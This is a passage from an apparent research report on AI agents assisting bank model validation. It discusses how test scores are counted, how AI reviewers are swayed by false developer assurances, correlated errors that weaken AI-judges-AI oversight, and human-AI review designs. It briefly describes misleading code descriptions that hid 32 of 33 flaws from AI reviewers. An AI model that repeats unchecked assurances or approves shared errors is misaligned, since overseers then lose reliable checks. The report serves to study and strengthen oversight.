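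The agent gets credit for detecting a fault only if P1 had not already reported it. P1's scripted tests already expose the scorecard's wrong weight, so an agent would get no detection credit for reporting it. The agent may still save time by explaining the cause or drafting the finding, and the protocol counts the time saved in hours. P1 initially missed the segment with 45 defaults, so an agent would get detection credit for challenging the developer's note about it.

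Other rules remove easy ways to score well. Some files contain harmless differences as decoys. An agent loses marks for reporting these as defects or for requesting unnecessary tests. If it repeats a false developer claim anywhere in its answer, the protocol counts the claim as endorsed, even if the agent disputes it in another paragraph. An agent that returns nothing usable is scored as having missed every fault in the file.

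Ahmadi Achachlouei tested the scoring on five simple scripted programs, or policies, with known behaviour. Each reviewed six versions of the scorecard, which contained five planted faults in total. Policy P1 reported three of the faults.

| Policy | Behaviour | Cases right | Faults found | Faults found beyond P1 | Other mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Gives the prepared correct answers | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | None |
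| Parrot | Repeats P1's findings | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | None |
| Escalate-all | Also asks for more evidence in every case | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 12 unnecessary actions |
| Decoy flagger | Also reports harmless differences | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 9 of 14 decoys reported as defects |
| Anchored | Also accepts the developer's statements | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 3 false claims endorsed |

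The four flawed policies score the same on the ordinary measures, and all three faults they report come from P1. A bank that bought an AI because it found "three faults out of five" might be paying for a copy of the bank's own test results. The anchored policy would be the most dangerous for a validator who defers to the AI. It reports every fault in P1's record, which makes it look thorough, and then repeats the developer's assurance about the faulty segment as if a second reviewer had reached the same conclusion.

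Ahmadi Achachlouei wrote the policies and the rules for scoring them, and did not test an AI agent. The results therefore show that the measures can distinguish known behaviours, but not how any real AI would behave. In the proposed pilot, an agent would review 24 files, and two validators would score its answers without knowing which version of the workflow produced them.

The protocol scores the agent's answer before anyone edits it, so it measures the AI alone. A bank could measure how often validators catch faults the AI missed by applying the same rule to the validator's review, crediting the validator only for faults that neither P1 nor the agent had reported.

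Earlier versions of this test passed all of their own checks but contained nine defects. In one version, the program that was supposed to compare the live scorecard with its specification never ran the live scorecard, so every comparison passed. In another, the wording of the files hinted at the answers. Three reworded hints still get past all 64 current checks, so a bank that builds its own test files would need someone other than their author to look for hints.

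### The break-even point

An agent that finds nothing new could still be worth buying if it saves enough time. Ahmadi Achachlouei gives the number of staff hours it must save per validation to pay for itself:

h* = (C / N + c) / r

Suppose a bank spends a fixed $100,000 to add the agent and spreads that cost over 20 validations. If each validation also adds $100 in non-staff costs and staff time costs $150 an hour, the agent must save 34 hours of staff time per validation to break even.

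The protocol deducts the time validators spend checking the agent's work from the hours saved. This is fair, but it makes the agent appear to save more time when validators check less. If the agent saves 45 hours and a careful validator spends 15 hours checking its draft, the net saving is 30 hours, which is too little for the agent to pass. If the validator spends only five hours checking, the net saving rises to 40 hours and the agent passes. The formula does not account for any defects missed as a result, so a bank has to measure defect detection separately, as the protocol does, and should do so before looking at the savings.

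### AI reviewers also trust reassurance

An AI reviewer reads the developer's claims before the validator does, and may defer to them. Liu and Gao (2026) tested this in software security in *Trusting the Tool*. They asked language models whether short C and C++ programs contained a security flaw, and supplied notes that supposedly came from an analysis tool. Each program had a flawed version and a repaired one. Across the study, 11 model configurations from four Chinese companies produced 16,572 reviews of programs from 916 such pairs.

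Some of the notes were false. A false assurance described a flawed program as having the safety check it lacked, for example by citing a line that did something else. A false alarm described a repaired program as lacking the check that the repair had added. A model could detect either kind by reading the program. Liu and Gao compared the results for false notes with those for true notes about the same parts of the same programs.

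False assurances reduced the share of flawed programs that one DeepSeek model caught from 75 to 64 percent. In a later round, they significantly reduced the share caught by four of seven other models, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 configurations. They raised the share of repaired programs that the DeepSeek model correctly cleared to 79 percent, from 67 percent after true notes. The model seems to have looked for a check when told it was missing, but had reason to look elsewhere when told it was present.

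The models could often spot the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked the DeepSeek model to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76 percent of the false assurances and 79 percent of the false alarms. During ordinary reviews, by their count, it had disputed a false assurance in only 28 percent of its answers and a false alarm in 80 percent. Failure to check doesn't fully explain the gap, since confirming that something is absent takes more searching than finding something present.

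A developer's note that calibration is acceptable is also an assurance. An AI reviewer with the same tendency would accept that note without investigating it, though it would investigate one that reported a problem. Its draft would then repeat the assurance to the validator, who might count the developer and the AI as two sources when the AI had only repeated the developer's claim. Auditors who discount an AI's warnings show a similar imbalance, and a validator who shared it would be least likely to question these assurances, which the AI had also checked less than the rest of the draft.

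Telling the models to be careful did not reliably improve detection. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64 to 82 percent on the first set of programs, but only from 38 to 45 percent on a new set, a gain that chance could explain. Having the DeepSeek model give a verdict before it received the notes raised detection by only five percentage points. The best method used a separate request to check every claim, then showed the reviewing model which claims the code contradicted. On unseen programs, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection from 54 to 66 percent. A second model improved from 78 to 84 percent, but that gain may have been due to chance.

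A bank could copy that method by having its AI extract every claim in the developer's file and check each one against the data before drafting anything. This should catch the calibration note, but it would not catch the missing breakdown of acceptances by group, because the developer made no claim about it.

Liu and Gao did not test the leading American models, and most of the models they used answered without extended reasoning. Stronger AI models may check more. The programs were also short. A model file contains many more assurances, so an AI has more opportunities to accept one without checking it.

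Developers could also exploit this tendency deliberately. Liu and Gao cite an experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which misleading descriptions of code changes, refined over several attempts, hid 32 of 33 real security flaws from AI review systems. Few bank developers would write misleading descriptions on purpose, but a developer who can run the bank's AI reviewer before submitting a file may keep rewording the documentation until the objections stop, without intending to deceive anyone.

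### Preference for their own work

AI models also tend to judge their own output too favourably. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, where Hong works. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. In an earlier round, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models averaged 65 percent of the available marks on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects.

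Planning research is closer to validation than a multiple-choice test is, because nobody supplies the list of questions. But Epoch's tasks do not involve model files, and the scores do not translate into a defect rate. The AI systems' preference for their own output matters more here than the scores do. If an AI drafts a finding and a validator rewrites it, a bank should not use the same AI to judge which version is better.

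Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability did not reduce this bias in models acting as judges and could make it worse.

In Okpala and colleagues' experiment, the bank's "developer" and "validator" crews ran on the same language models. DeepSeek-R1 powered both the agent that wrote the developers' documentation and the agent that checked it for compliance. GPT-3.5 Turbo powered the agents that trained the model and the one that replicated it. The experiment had no comparison with a different language model, so nobody can tell how much sharing models contributed to the favourable reviews.

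### How often models make the same mistake

A bank might try to avoid this by buying its validation AI from another company. That helps only if models from different companies make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

In one set of results, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In another set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, two models that were both wrong agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

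Models from the same company overlapped more, but the difference was modest. In the set of 71, a shared company added about two percentage points to the agreement rate after Kim and colleagues controlled for accuracy. Accuracy mattered more, as their regression predicted that two models from different companies would agree on about 60 percent of their shared errors if both had average accuracy, or about 74 percent if both were one standard deviation more accurate. In the set of 349, a shared company added nearly seven points and a shared underlying design nearly eight.

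So a bank that chooses two excellent models from different companies may get less variety than it expects. Some of the overlap in mistakes could come from errors in the answer key, since two good models that agree on the right answer would both be marked wrong if the key is wrong. The tested models are also old. But Kim and colleagues report that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that pattern has continued, today's best models may overlap even more.

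An AI that marks another AI's work can approve errors that both make. If two models both get the same 100 questions wrong and their answers match on 60, a model that judges the other by its own answers will approve those 60. If the models chose wrong answers at random, it would approve about 33. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. The judges underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers wrong when they did not know the answers themselves.

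If a bank's developers have a better AI than its validators do, the validators' AI could therefore raise many mistaken objections. After dismissing enough of them, validators might start to dismiss correct ones too.

These were mostly multiple-choice questions, and agreeing on a wrong answer is different from overlooking the same defect. A third set comes closer to a validator's judgments. Twenty models rated how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions. Where their ratings differed from human ratings, they tended to differ in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 between typical models from different companies. The human ratings were subjective, so the models were not necessarily wrong, but the result suggests that a person can bring a view that a second AI would not. Anchoring is likely to reduce that advantage if the person reads the AI's rating first.

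People and AI can also make mistakes on the same cases. The study of human raters found that they did worse where the AI erred. No published study measures how much the defects an AI misses in a model file overlap with those a bank validator would miss.

### When the developer uses the same AI

In the earlier example, 20 of 100 models are defective and the AI can find 16 of them. If the developers have the same AI as the validators, they can run it first and fix what it finds. The validators then receive 100 models, four of them defective, and the AI may recommend approving all 100.

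The bank is better off because fewer defective models reach the validators. But the AI's recommendation now adds almost nothing, since the developers have already corrected the defects it could find. The AI's answers vary, so a second run might find one of the remaining four, but finding them depends almost entirely on the validator's own work. A validator who remembers that the tool finds 80 percent of defects, and treats its approval as a fresh test, would trust it far too much.

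The problem is worse if the developers' AI also introduces defects. It might build a scorecard on loans from an unusually good year because it treats the period as representative, and a validation AI from the same family could accept the choice for the same reason. If such shared judgments cut the validation AI's detection rate from 80 to 60 percent, a validator who deferred to it could do worse than one working alone, as in the earlier example.

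Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, recommend using AI judges from different model families, measuring how often they disagree, and adding rule-based checks and expert review. They work for Prometeia, a consultancy, and base this advice on experience rather than a measured result. Kim and colleagues' figures suggest that using different model families would help somewhat, but that agreement among several AI judges would still be weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent judges.

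A scripted test that recalculates defaults in every segment does not depend on whether the developer's note sways a language model's assessment. Scripted tests can still contain their author's mistakes. Ahmadi Achachlouei wrote both the reference scorecard and the separate live version from one specification, and acknowledges that the two could share an error that no comparison would reveal.

Kim and colleagues advise checking an AI judge against known correct answers for each model it will assess, rather than relying on one general accuracy figure. A bank can measure the overlap in the same way, by planting defects in files that its developers prepared with their usual AI and counting how many the validators' AI finds. A detection rate from files that people wrote without AI could be much too high.

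## Trials of when and how to show the recommendation

A bank could withhold the AI's recommendation until a validator has recorded a judgment, supply the AI's test results without a verdict, show the recommendation only for some models, or have the AI argue against approval. Researchers have tested versions of these designs, mostly with tasks that take minutes and often with participants who are not experts.

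### Deciding before seeing the AI's verdict

In a commit-first review, validators record a judgment before they see the AI's recommendation. They have to search the file without the AI's findings, and the bank can see which concerns they raised on their own and which they later dropped. Researchers call this kind of design "cognitive forcing" because it interrupts the habit of accepting a suggestion as soon as it appears.

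Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 online participants to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and choose a substitute for it. A simulated AI recognized the right ingredient in 75 percent of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

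When the AI was wrong, people working without it picked the right ingredient 49 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for those who saw its suggestion at once and 27 percent for those with a forcing design. Forcing designs therefore prevented about half of the accuracy loss from wrong advice. Across all the meals, however, the two groups with AI were about equally accurate, at 56 and 57 percent, so people with forcing designs apparently gained less from the AI when it was right.

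People who answered first still moved towards the AI's suggestions. About half of them probably chose the right ingredient at first, because they made that choice under the same conditions as people with no AI. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs. If commit-first did as well as the average of the three, participants abandoned more than two-fifths of their correct first answers after seeing a wrong suggestion.

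Researchers measure such movement as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) / (AI's judgment − first judgment)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the AI, and 1 means the person adopted its answer. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk, in which the average weight was about 0.54. If a validator rates the segment with 45 defaults as 4 on a five-point severity scale, the AI rates it 2, and the validator settles on 3, the weight is 0.5. The bank needs the validator's first rating to calculate the weight. Commit-first review records that rating, so it would at least let the bank detect anchoring that the review failed to prevent.

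Tests on professionals have had mixed results. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded a provisional reading first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer but found the AI less useful. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations caused, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

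Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared the two orders. Seventy US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Doctors who answered first and then saw the AI's analysis raised their average score from 75 to 82 percent. Those who could use the AI from the start scored 85 percent. The three-point gap could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who started with the AI scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. Among doctors who followed the instructions, those who answered first took about 15 percent longer per case (723 seconds compared with 631).

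In this trial, the AI alone scored nearly 90 percent, and the researchers planted no errors in its answers. Anchoring on an AI that accurate usually helps. The trial is therefore useful evidence of the drawbacks of commit-first review when the AI is right, but it provides little evidence of the benefits when the AI is wrong.

Everett and colleagues also found that the AI anchored on the doctors' answers. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and the AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, the AI's own list included all three of a doctor's first diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent in matched cases where the AI had not seen a doctor's answers. A validator whose AI repeated the validator's own concerns would probably take this as confirmation. The bank should therefore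 keep the validator's notes away from the AI until the AI has finished its draft.

Trials are also more useful if they record why people change their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. Residents who changed a rating often said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, while those who changed only their confidence mostly said that they trusted the AI more than their own judgment. If a validator becomes more confident for that second reason, the added confidence doesn't come from any checking.

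People do not always dislike having to answer first. Participants in the meal experiment found the forcing designs more complex but did not like them significantly less. They tended to perform worse with the designs they trusted and preferred, so a bank should not choose a procedure by asking validators which they like. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 98 percent of the doctors who answered first enjoyed working with the tool, although doctors who volunteer for such a trial probably like AI already.

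For the scorecard, the first judgment could be a short list of concerns rather than a complete validation. The validator could spend a day with the file and then lock the list, with a provisional severity for each concern and a note of any missing evidence. The list might include the segment with 45 defaults and the lack of a breakdown by group. The validator would then see the AI's draft beside the list and would have to give a reason for dropping any concern.

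Commit-first review may work better against errors of omission than the meal experiment suggests. In that experiment, the AI contradicted people's answers, whereas an AI draft that leaves out the district study doesn't contradict the validator's concern about it. A recommendation to approve would still imply that the concern was unimportant. The main drawback is the day of reading required, and a validator in a hurry could lock an almost empty list.

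A bank could ask validators to read the file before the AI's summary. In an experiment reported in *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries swayed people's opinions of products more when they appeared before customer reviews than after them. The customer reviews had the same influence in either position.

### Evidence without a verdict

A bank could also remove the recommendation and keep the rest of the AI's work. Miller (2023) proposed this approach, called "evaluative AI", in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*. The person chooses a hypothesis, such as "the scorecard is well calibrated in every segment", and the machine presents evidence for and against it. The machine may also rule out unlikely options or suggest new hypotheses, but it does not necessarily recommend one. Validators would have no recommendation to accept and would choose which questions to pursue.

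*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments that compared showing people evidence for and against each option with giving them ordinary recommendations or explanations alone. People shown the evidence made more accurate decisions than those given recommendations and relied less on wrong advice, but were slightly more likely to reject correct advice. They did not take longer to decide, according to *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024). In that paper's own experiment, which added written descriptions to make the evidence easier to understand, decisions did not improve significantly, and participants engaged little with the evidence.

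A larger test on experts also casts doubt on withholding a clear recommendation. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care doctors up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The doctors chose among combinations of fluids and drugs that support blood pressure, and five specialists had rated every combination beforehand.

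| What doctors saw | Chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors did significantly better with one recommendation than with options to avoid, although no form of advice differed significantly from no advice. They still deferred to the single recommendation somewhat too much. They chose the AI's treatment in 26.8 percent of decisions when they could see it and 8.0 percent when they could not, and the increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones. When the recommendation was poor, however, many chose a similar treatment instead, and these choices were optimal much more often than less similar ones. Some doctors wrote that the AI had made them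 think harder about the patient.

Validators may have less opportunity to adapt a bad recommendation in this way. A doctor can give a little more fluid than the AI suggests, but the only step between approving and rejecting a model is approving it with conditions. If the scorecard's fault calls for rejection, a validator who moves from "approve" to "approve with minor conditions" has still approved the scorecard. The options to consider were also a shortlist of answers, not evidence for and against an answer the validator has chosen to examine.

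For the scorecard, the AI could supply the results of the 40 test inputs and a table of predicted and actual defaults in every segment, without comment. It could add open questions, such as what evidence shows that district is not a proxy for a protected characteristic. The validator would write the findings, rate their severity and make the recommendation. Much of the time that AI saves on report writing would be lost. The AI would also still choose what to include, so this approach would do more to prevent errors of commission than errors of omission.

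Working through a list of results can be reassuring. In a preliminary test by Liu and Gao, a language model judged 10 of 30 pairs of programs correctly without help. When it received facts about the programs as a checklist, it judged only five or six pairs correctly, because it rated more programs safe after completing the list. Nobody has shown that validators react the same way, but seeing 40 passed tests could easily make a missing test seem unimportant.

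### Explanations and warnings beside a verdict

Many systems show an explanation with the recommendation so that people will notice bad reasoning. Whether this works depends largely on how hard the explanation is to check. *AI Watchdog* summarizes five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only if checking them took less effort than solving the task independently. It also cites other research in which explanations made people more likely to accept incorrect recommendations.

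If an AI writes that a segment had 45 defaults against a predicted 20 and links to the rows of data, a validator can check the claim in minutes. To check a claim that utilization is an adequate basis for lending to this population, the validator has to repeat most of the conceptual assessment. The second explanation may sound more expert but give the validator less help in disagreeing.

People may not read the evidence they are given links to. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), which tested doctors on dermatology questions, concludes that citations meant to encourage checking can become a substitute for it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite earlier research in which people opened a source link only 22 to 28 percent of the time.

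Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach in their own experiment, giving 208 online workers an AI's verdicts on factual claims and two source documents that opened in the same window. The workers rated the documents as the most useful information, but consulted them less when the AI also gave a written explanation. Those who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied more on the documents. In pilot sessions without a time limit, people had often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task to make people pay attention to the AI. A bank could use this tendency to read the documents by opening the relevant page of the model file first and showing the AI's explanation only when the validator clicks for it.

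A simpler measure is to tell people how often the AI is wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had participants classify fictitious tissue samples with an AI that made systematic mistakes. People who read that it was wrong 20 percent of the time followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who read that it was right 80 percent of the time. In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also made people less likely to pick up the AI's bias, which they could otherwise carry into later decisions made without the AI. But in a third experiment, people with both the AI and the warning still made more errors than people working alone.

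The carry-over matters to a bank because validators who use an AI that never checks calibration by segment might stop checking it themselves, even on files they review without AI. A notice on the scorecard draft could list the number and kinds of planted defects the AI missed in its last test. The notice would cost almost nothing, but it may lose its effect over the years if validators see it on every file.

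### Withholding the AI's view in some cases

A bank might show the AI's recommendation only where doing so improves decisions. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) developed a method for deciding which cases to automate and when to show people the AI's assessment. They tested it on fact-checking, where people classified statements as true or false.

The method requires one measured curve, V(x). It gives the share of statements that people classify correctly when the AI tells them that the probability of a statement being true is x. If the AI's probabilities are accurate, an AI that decides alone is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The designer should automate a case when:

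V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

People should decide the remaining cases. Whether they should see the AI's assessment depends on the shape of the curve. If it bends upwards, people do better on average when they see 0.4 for one statement and 0.6 for another than when they see 0.5 for both. If it bends downwards over some range, hiding the exact figures can improve accuracy. This might happen, for example, if people stop making an effort when the AI seems confident.

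Agarwal and colleagues measured the curve by having 1,501 people each check 30 statements, shown with GPT-4o's probability that each was true. When the AI rated the chances as even, people were right 62 percent of the time. When it put the probability below 33 percent or above 69 percent, people would have done better by copying it. The curve bent upwards overall, so by their method, full disclosure was the better choice. They then tested five policies on a second group of about 2,000 people.

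| Policy | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three AI probability levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without AI | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with AI | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have scored about 73.3 percent. Showing its assessment helped people when they had to decide every case, but made almost no difference once the AI handled the cases where it was confident. Showing the assessment as one of three levels worked as well as showing exact probabilities.

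People also spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50 percent chance. Yet when the AI was confident, people did worse than it did mainly because they deferred to it too little. They overestimated the quality of their own information. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of radiologists, who judged their own information well but gave the AI too little weight. Validators might resemble the radiologists more than the online fact-checkers, but nobody has measured the curve for validators.

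The result is different with a newer AI. Using the same curve, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol with web search would classify 86.4 percent of statements correctly on its own. The best division of work between people and the AI would raise this to 86.7 percent, while showing people the AI's assessments and letting them decide every case would lower it to 83.0 percent.

A bank cannot simply apply this rule to approvals, because supervisors expect individuals to challenge models. The rule in this form also counts every error equally. Suppose the AI gives each of 1,000 models a 2 percent chance of a serious defect, and 20 prove defective. Approving them all automatically produces 20 errors. Validators who reviewed them might miss six defects and object to 44 sound models, making 50 errors, so accuracy alone favours automation. But if a missed defect counts ten times as much as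 a needless objection, the weighted total is 200 for automation and 104 for human review. The method can accommodate other objectives, so a bank could add such weights. It would still need accurate probabilities from its AI, and it seldom learns which approvals were wrong.

The approach is easier to apply to parts of a validation. On the scorecard, the bank could use scripts to determine whether the live system returns the specified score, show the AI's segment table from the start, and withhold the AI's severity ratings and recommendation until the validator has recorded their own. The bank should be wary of withholding the AI's view only when its confidence is low, because its confidence may be high even when it has missed the district question. Withholding the draft on a random tenth of files would avoid this problem and give validators some practice at working alone.

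An AI that sometimes declines to advise may also change how people treat its later advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found that participants classed as experts accepted 67.2 percent of later advice from such an AI, compared with 41.4 percent from one that had always advised. The two groups had accepted advice at similar rates beforehand. The experts whose AI had abstained also gave correct final answers more often. Higher acceptance would help a bank whose validators dismiss good warnings, but it could make validators who already defer to approvals defer more.

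### An AI that argues against approval

An AI could play devil's advocate, as people are asked to do in some organizations, and write the best case against approval instead of recommending it. This would give a validator specific objections to test, perhaps including one about the missing district evidence. Direct tests of language-model critics on expert reviewers are hard to find. Most of the relevant experiments gave people arguments on both sides.

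In the first study in *Confirmation bias*, online workers who read AI arguments for both answers did better on the questions the AI got wrong, but not overall. The odds they gave the AI's answer rose about 2.9-fold, compared with 5-fold among people who had not read the arguments. Reading both sides may have made them harder to mislead, but they also gave less accurate probabilities for their final answers.

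In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had two AI systems debate questions about stories that the human judges could not read. Judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without help. When a single AI argued for an assigned answer that might be wrong, judges agreed with it more as it became more capable, and their accuracy fell. Validators are in a similar position when they receive a fluent approval recommendation with no opposing argument.

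Debate has helped judges much less when they had the same information as the debaters. A validator has the whole model file, so debate might help only a little. But few validators can read all of a long file closely, and a debater that points to an overlooked table could still be useful.

Validators may simply defer to an AI critic's objections rather than to a recommendation. In the sepsis experiment, the AI similarly listed treatments to avoid. When that advice was poor, doctors chose one of the listed treatments in only 4.1 percent of decisions, compared with 15.5 percent among doctors without AI. Sivaraman and colleagues interpret this as reliance on the AI even when it warned against good treatments. But the auditors who received an AI's evidence against a client's estimate gave it too little weight. Validators could make either mistake, depending partly on how awkward it would be to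 act on the objection.

The bank should tell validators when it has instructed the AI to object. If the AI objects to every model, the fact that it objected is not evidence of a defect, though the content of the objection can be. Each objection to the scorecard should therefore cite a place in the file or propose a test that could settle it. An objection such as "defaults in this segment were more than twice the prediction" meets that standard, unlike "the model may not generalize."

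Validators need time to check the critic's objections, even when the objections are wrong. Ten objections that each take an hour to resolve would add more than a working day to the validation of a sound model. A bank could run the critic on models it has good reason to think are sound and count how many objections validators uphold. If they uphold many, the critic has replaced one error, approving flawed models, with another, rejecting sound ones.

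### The designs compared

| Design | Error it mainly targets | Strength of evidence | Time | Tested on experts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit-first review | Omission, and anchoring on severity | Moderate, with conflicting results | From no increase to about 15% more in short trials; perhaps a day per model file | Yes, with mixed results |
| Evidence without a verdict | Commission | Weak, with conflicting results | No increase in one experiment, but validators must write more themselves | Only a related design, with discouraging results |
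| Explanations that are easy to check | Commission | Moderate | Little, if the evidence is beside the claim | Yes, but citations sometimes replaced checking |
| Warnings about AI errors | Commission | Moderate, from three similar experiments | Almost none | No |
| Selective disclosure | Wasted effort and poor overrides | Strong for fact-checking, weak for validation | Saves time where the AI decides | Little |
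| AI critic or debate | Omission, and unearned approval | Weak for validation | Time to test every objection | Only indirectly |

A bank could combine several of these designs, but the order would matter. If validators read a critic's objections before recording their own concerns, the objections would direct their first search much as an approval draft would. The scripted test results can safely come first because validators need them and can rerun them. Validators should then list their own concerns before seeing the critic's objections and, last, any AI verdict.

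## Trials of dissent, accountability and monitoring

A bank can also change the people and incentives around the validator. It could appoint someone to argue against approval, have a second person validate the model without AI, train validators on the AI's failures, or plant defects to see which validators find them. Researchers have tested most of these measures on students, managers, pilots or airport staff, but not on model validators.

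### Sincere dissenters and official challengers

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against a proposal. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared this role with sincere disagreement. Nemeth describes the method in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds. In each group, one member worked for the experimenters and typed the same scripted objections. In some groups this dissenter disagreed with the majority without being assigned a role. In others the experimenters had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate. Depending on the group, the other members knew that this devil's advocate believed the objections, knew that they did not, or had no information either way.

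Participants who faced the sincere dissenter later proposed more solutions, and more creative ones. All three kinds of devil's advocate had less effect, even the one known to believe the objections. In an earlier experiment on compensation for an injury, people who faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons for their own position.

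An official challenger could therefore make a validator more confident in the AI's recommendation. The risk is probably smaller for objections that data can settle, because anyone can check whether a segment had 45 defaults when the model predicted 20. The challenger's sincerity may matter more for questions of judgment, such as whether utilization alone is enough to justify lending. Nemeth and colleagues also counted solutions, and a person who thinks of more solutions does not necessarily find more defects.

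*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers that is closer to validators' work because it measured which information people looked for. Groups of three tend to seek information that supports the option they already favour, and real disagreement within the group countered this tendency better than a devil's advocate did. A devil's advocate may still be useful in addition to real disagreement. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey (2008) found that groups with both were less inclined to persist with a losing investment.

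A bank cannot order sincere disagreement, but it can find it by having two validators record their views of the scorecard separately. If one of them doubts the scorecard, the bank should ask that person to present the doubts to the approving committee. It should not call this person the devil's advocate, because in the experiment the label alone weakened an argument that the speaker believed.

### A second validator without the AI

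A second validator who never sees the AI's output could supply that kind of disagreement. This person should not see the first validator's report either, because it would pass on the AI's findings.

Adding a second reader who sees the same AI draft may achieve little. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew a simulated aircraft alone or in pairs. Their automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Pairs made about as many errors as individuals. Both members of a pair watched the same display, and the co-pilot also had arithmetic problems to solve, so the experiment does not show what a partner without the aid would have caught.

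In the earlier example, the AI misses four of 20 defective models, and a validator who accepts 60 percent of its approvals unchecked reduces the misses to 2.88. A second validator with the same AI and the same habits would reduce them to about 2.1, but only if the two validators' lapses were unrelated. A blind second validator who finds 70 percent of the remaining defective models would reduce the misses to about 0.9. If people and the AI share blind spots, so that each validator finds only 35 percent of the AI's misses when checking, the first validator leaves 3.44 misses and the blind second validator reduces them to about 2.2.

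A full second validation roughly doubles the staff time, so a bank would have to reserve it for its most consequential models and a few others chosen at random. For a further random share, one validator could do the whole job without AI. The selection should be random because managers would otherwise tend to choose the easy models. The bank could still run the AI after the validator has finished and before anyone approves the model.

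These unaided validations would also give the bank a baseline for distinguishing deference to the AI from lack of knowledge. A bank that validates 40 models a year and randomly selects a tenth of them for unaided validation would get only four a year, which is useful practice but too few for reliable statistics.

### Accountable for what?

Holding people accountable can reduce automation errors, depending on what they are accountable for. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested this with students in a simulated flight task. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Making them accountable for other things, such as their speed, did not help. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) earlier reported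 less bias among people who felt accountable for accuracy or performance.

In a separate experiment, 52 students identified friends and enemies in a combat simulation, using an aid that was right 60 or 80 percent of the time. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports that students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but that this difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their performance.

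Accountability had less effect on professionals. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested professional pilots in flight scenarios and found that making them accountable did not significantly affect their performance. A post hoc analysis found that pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

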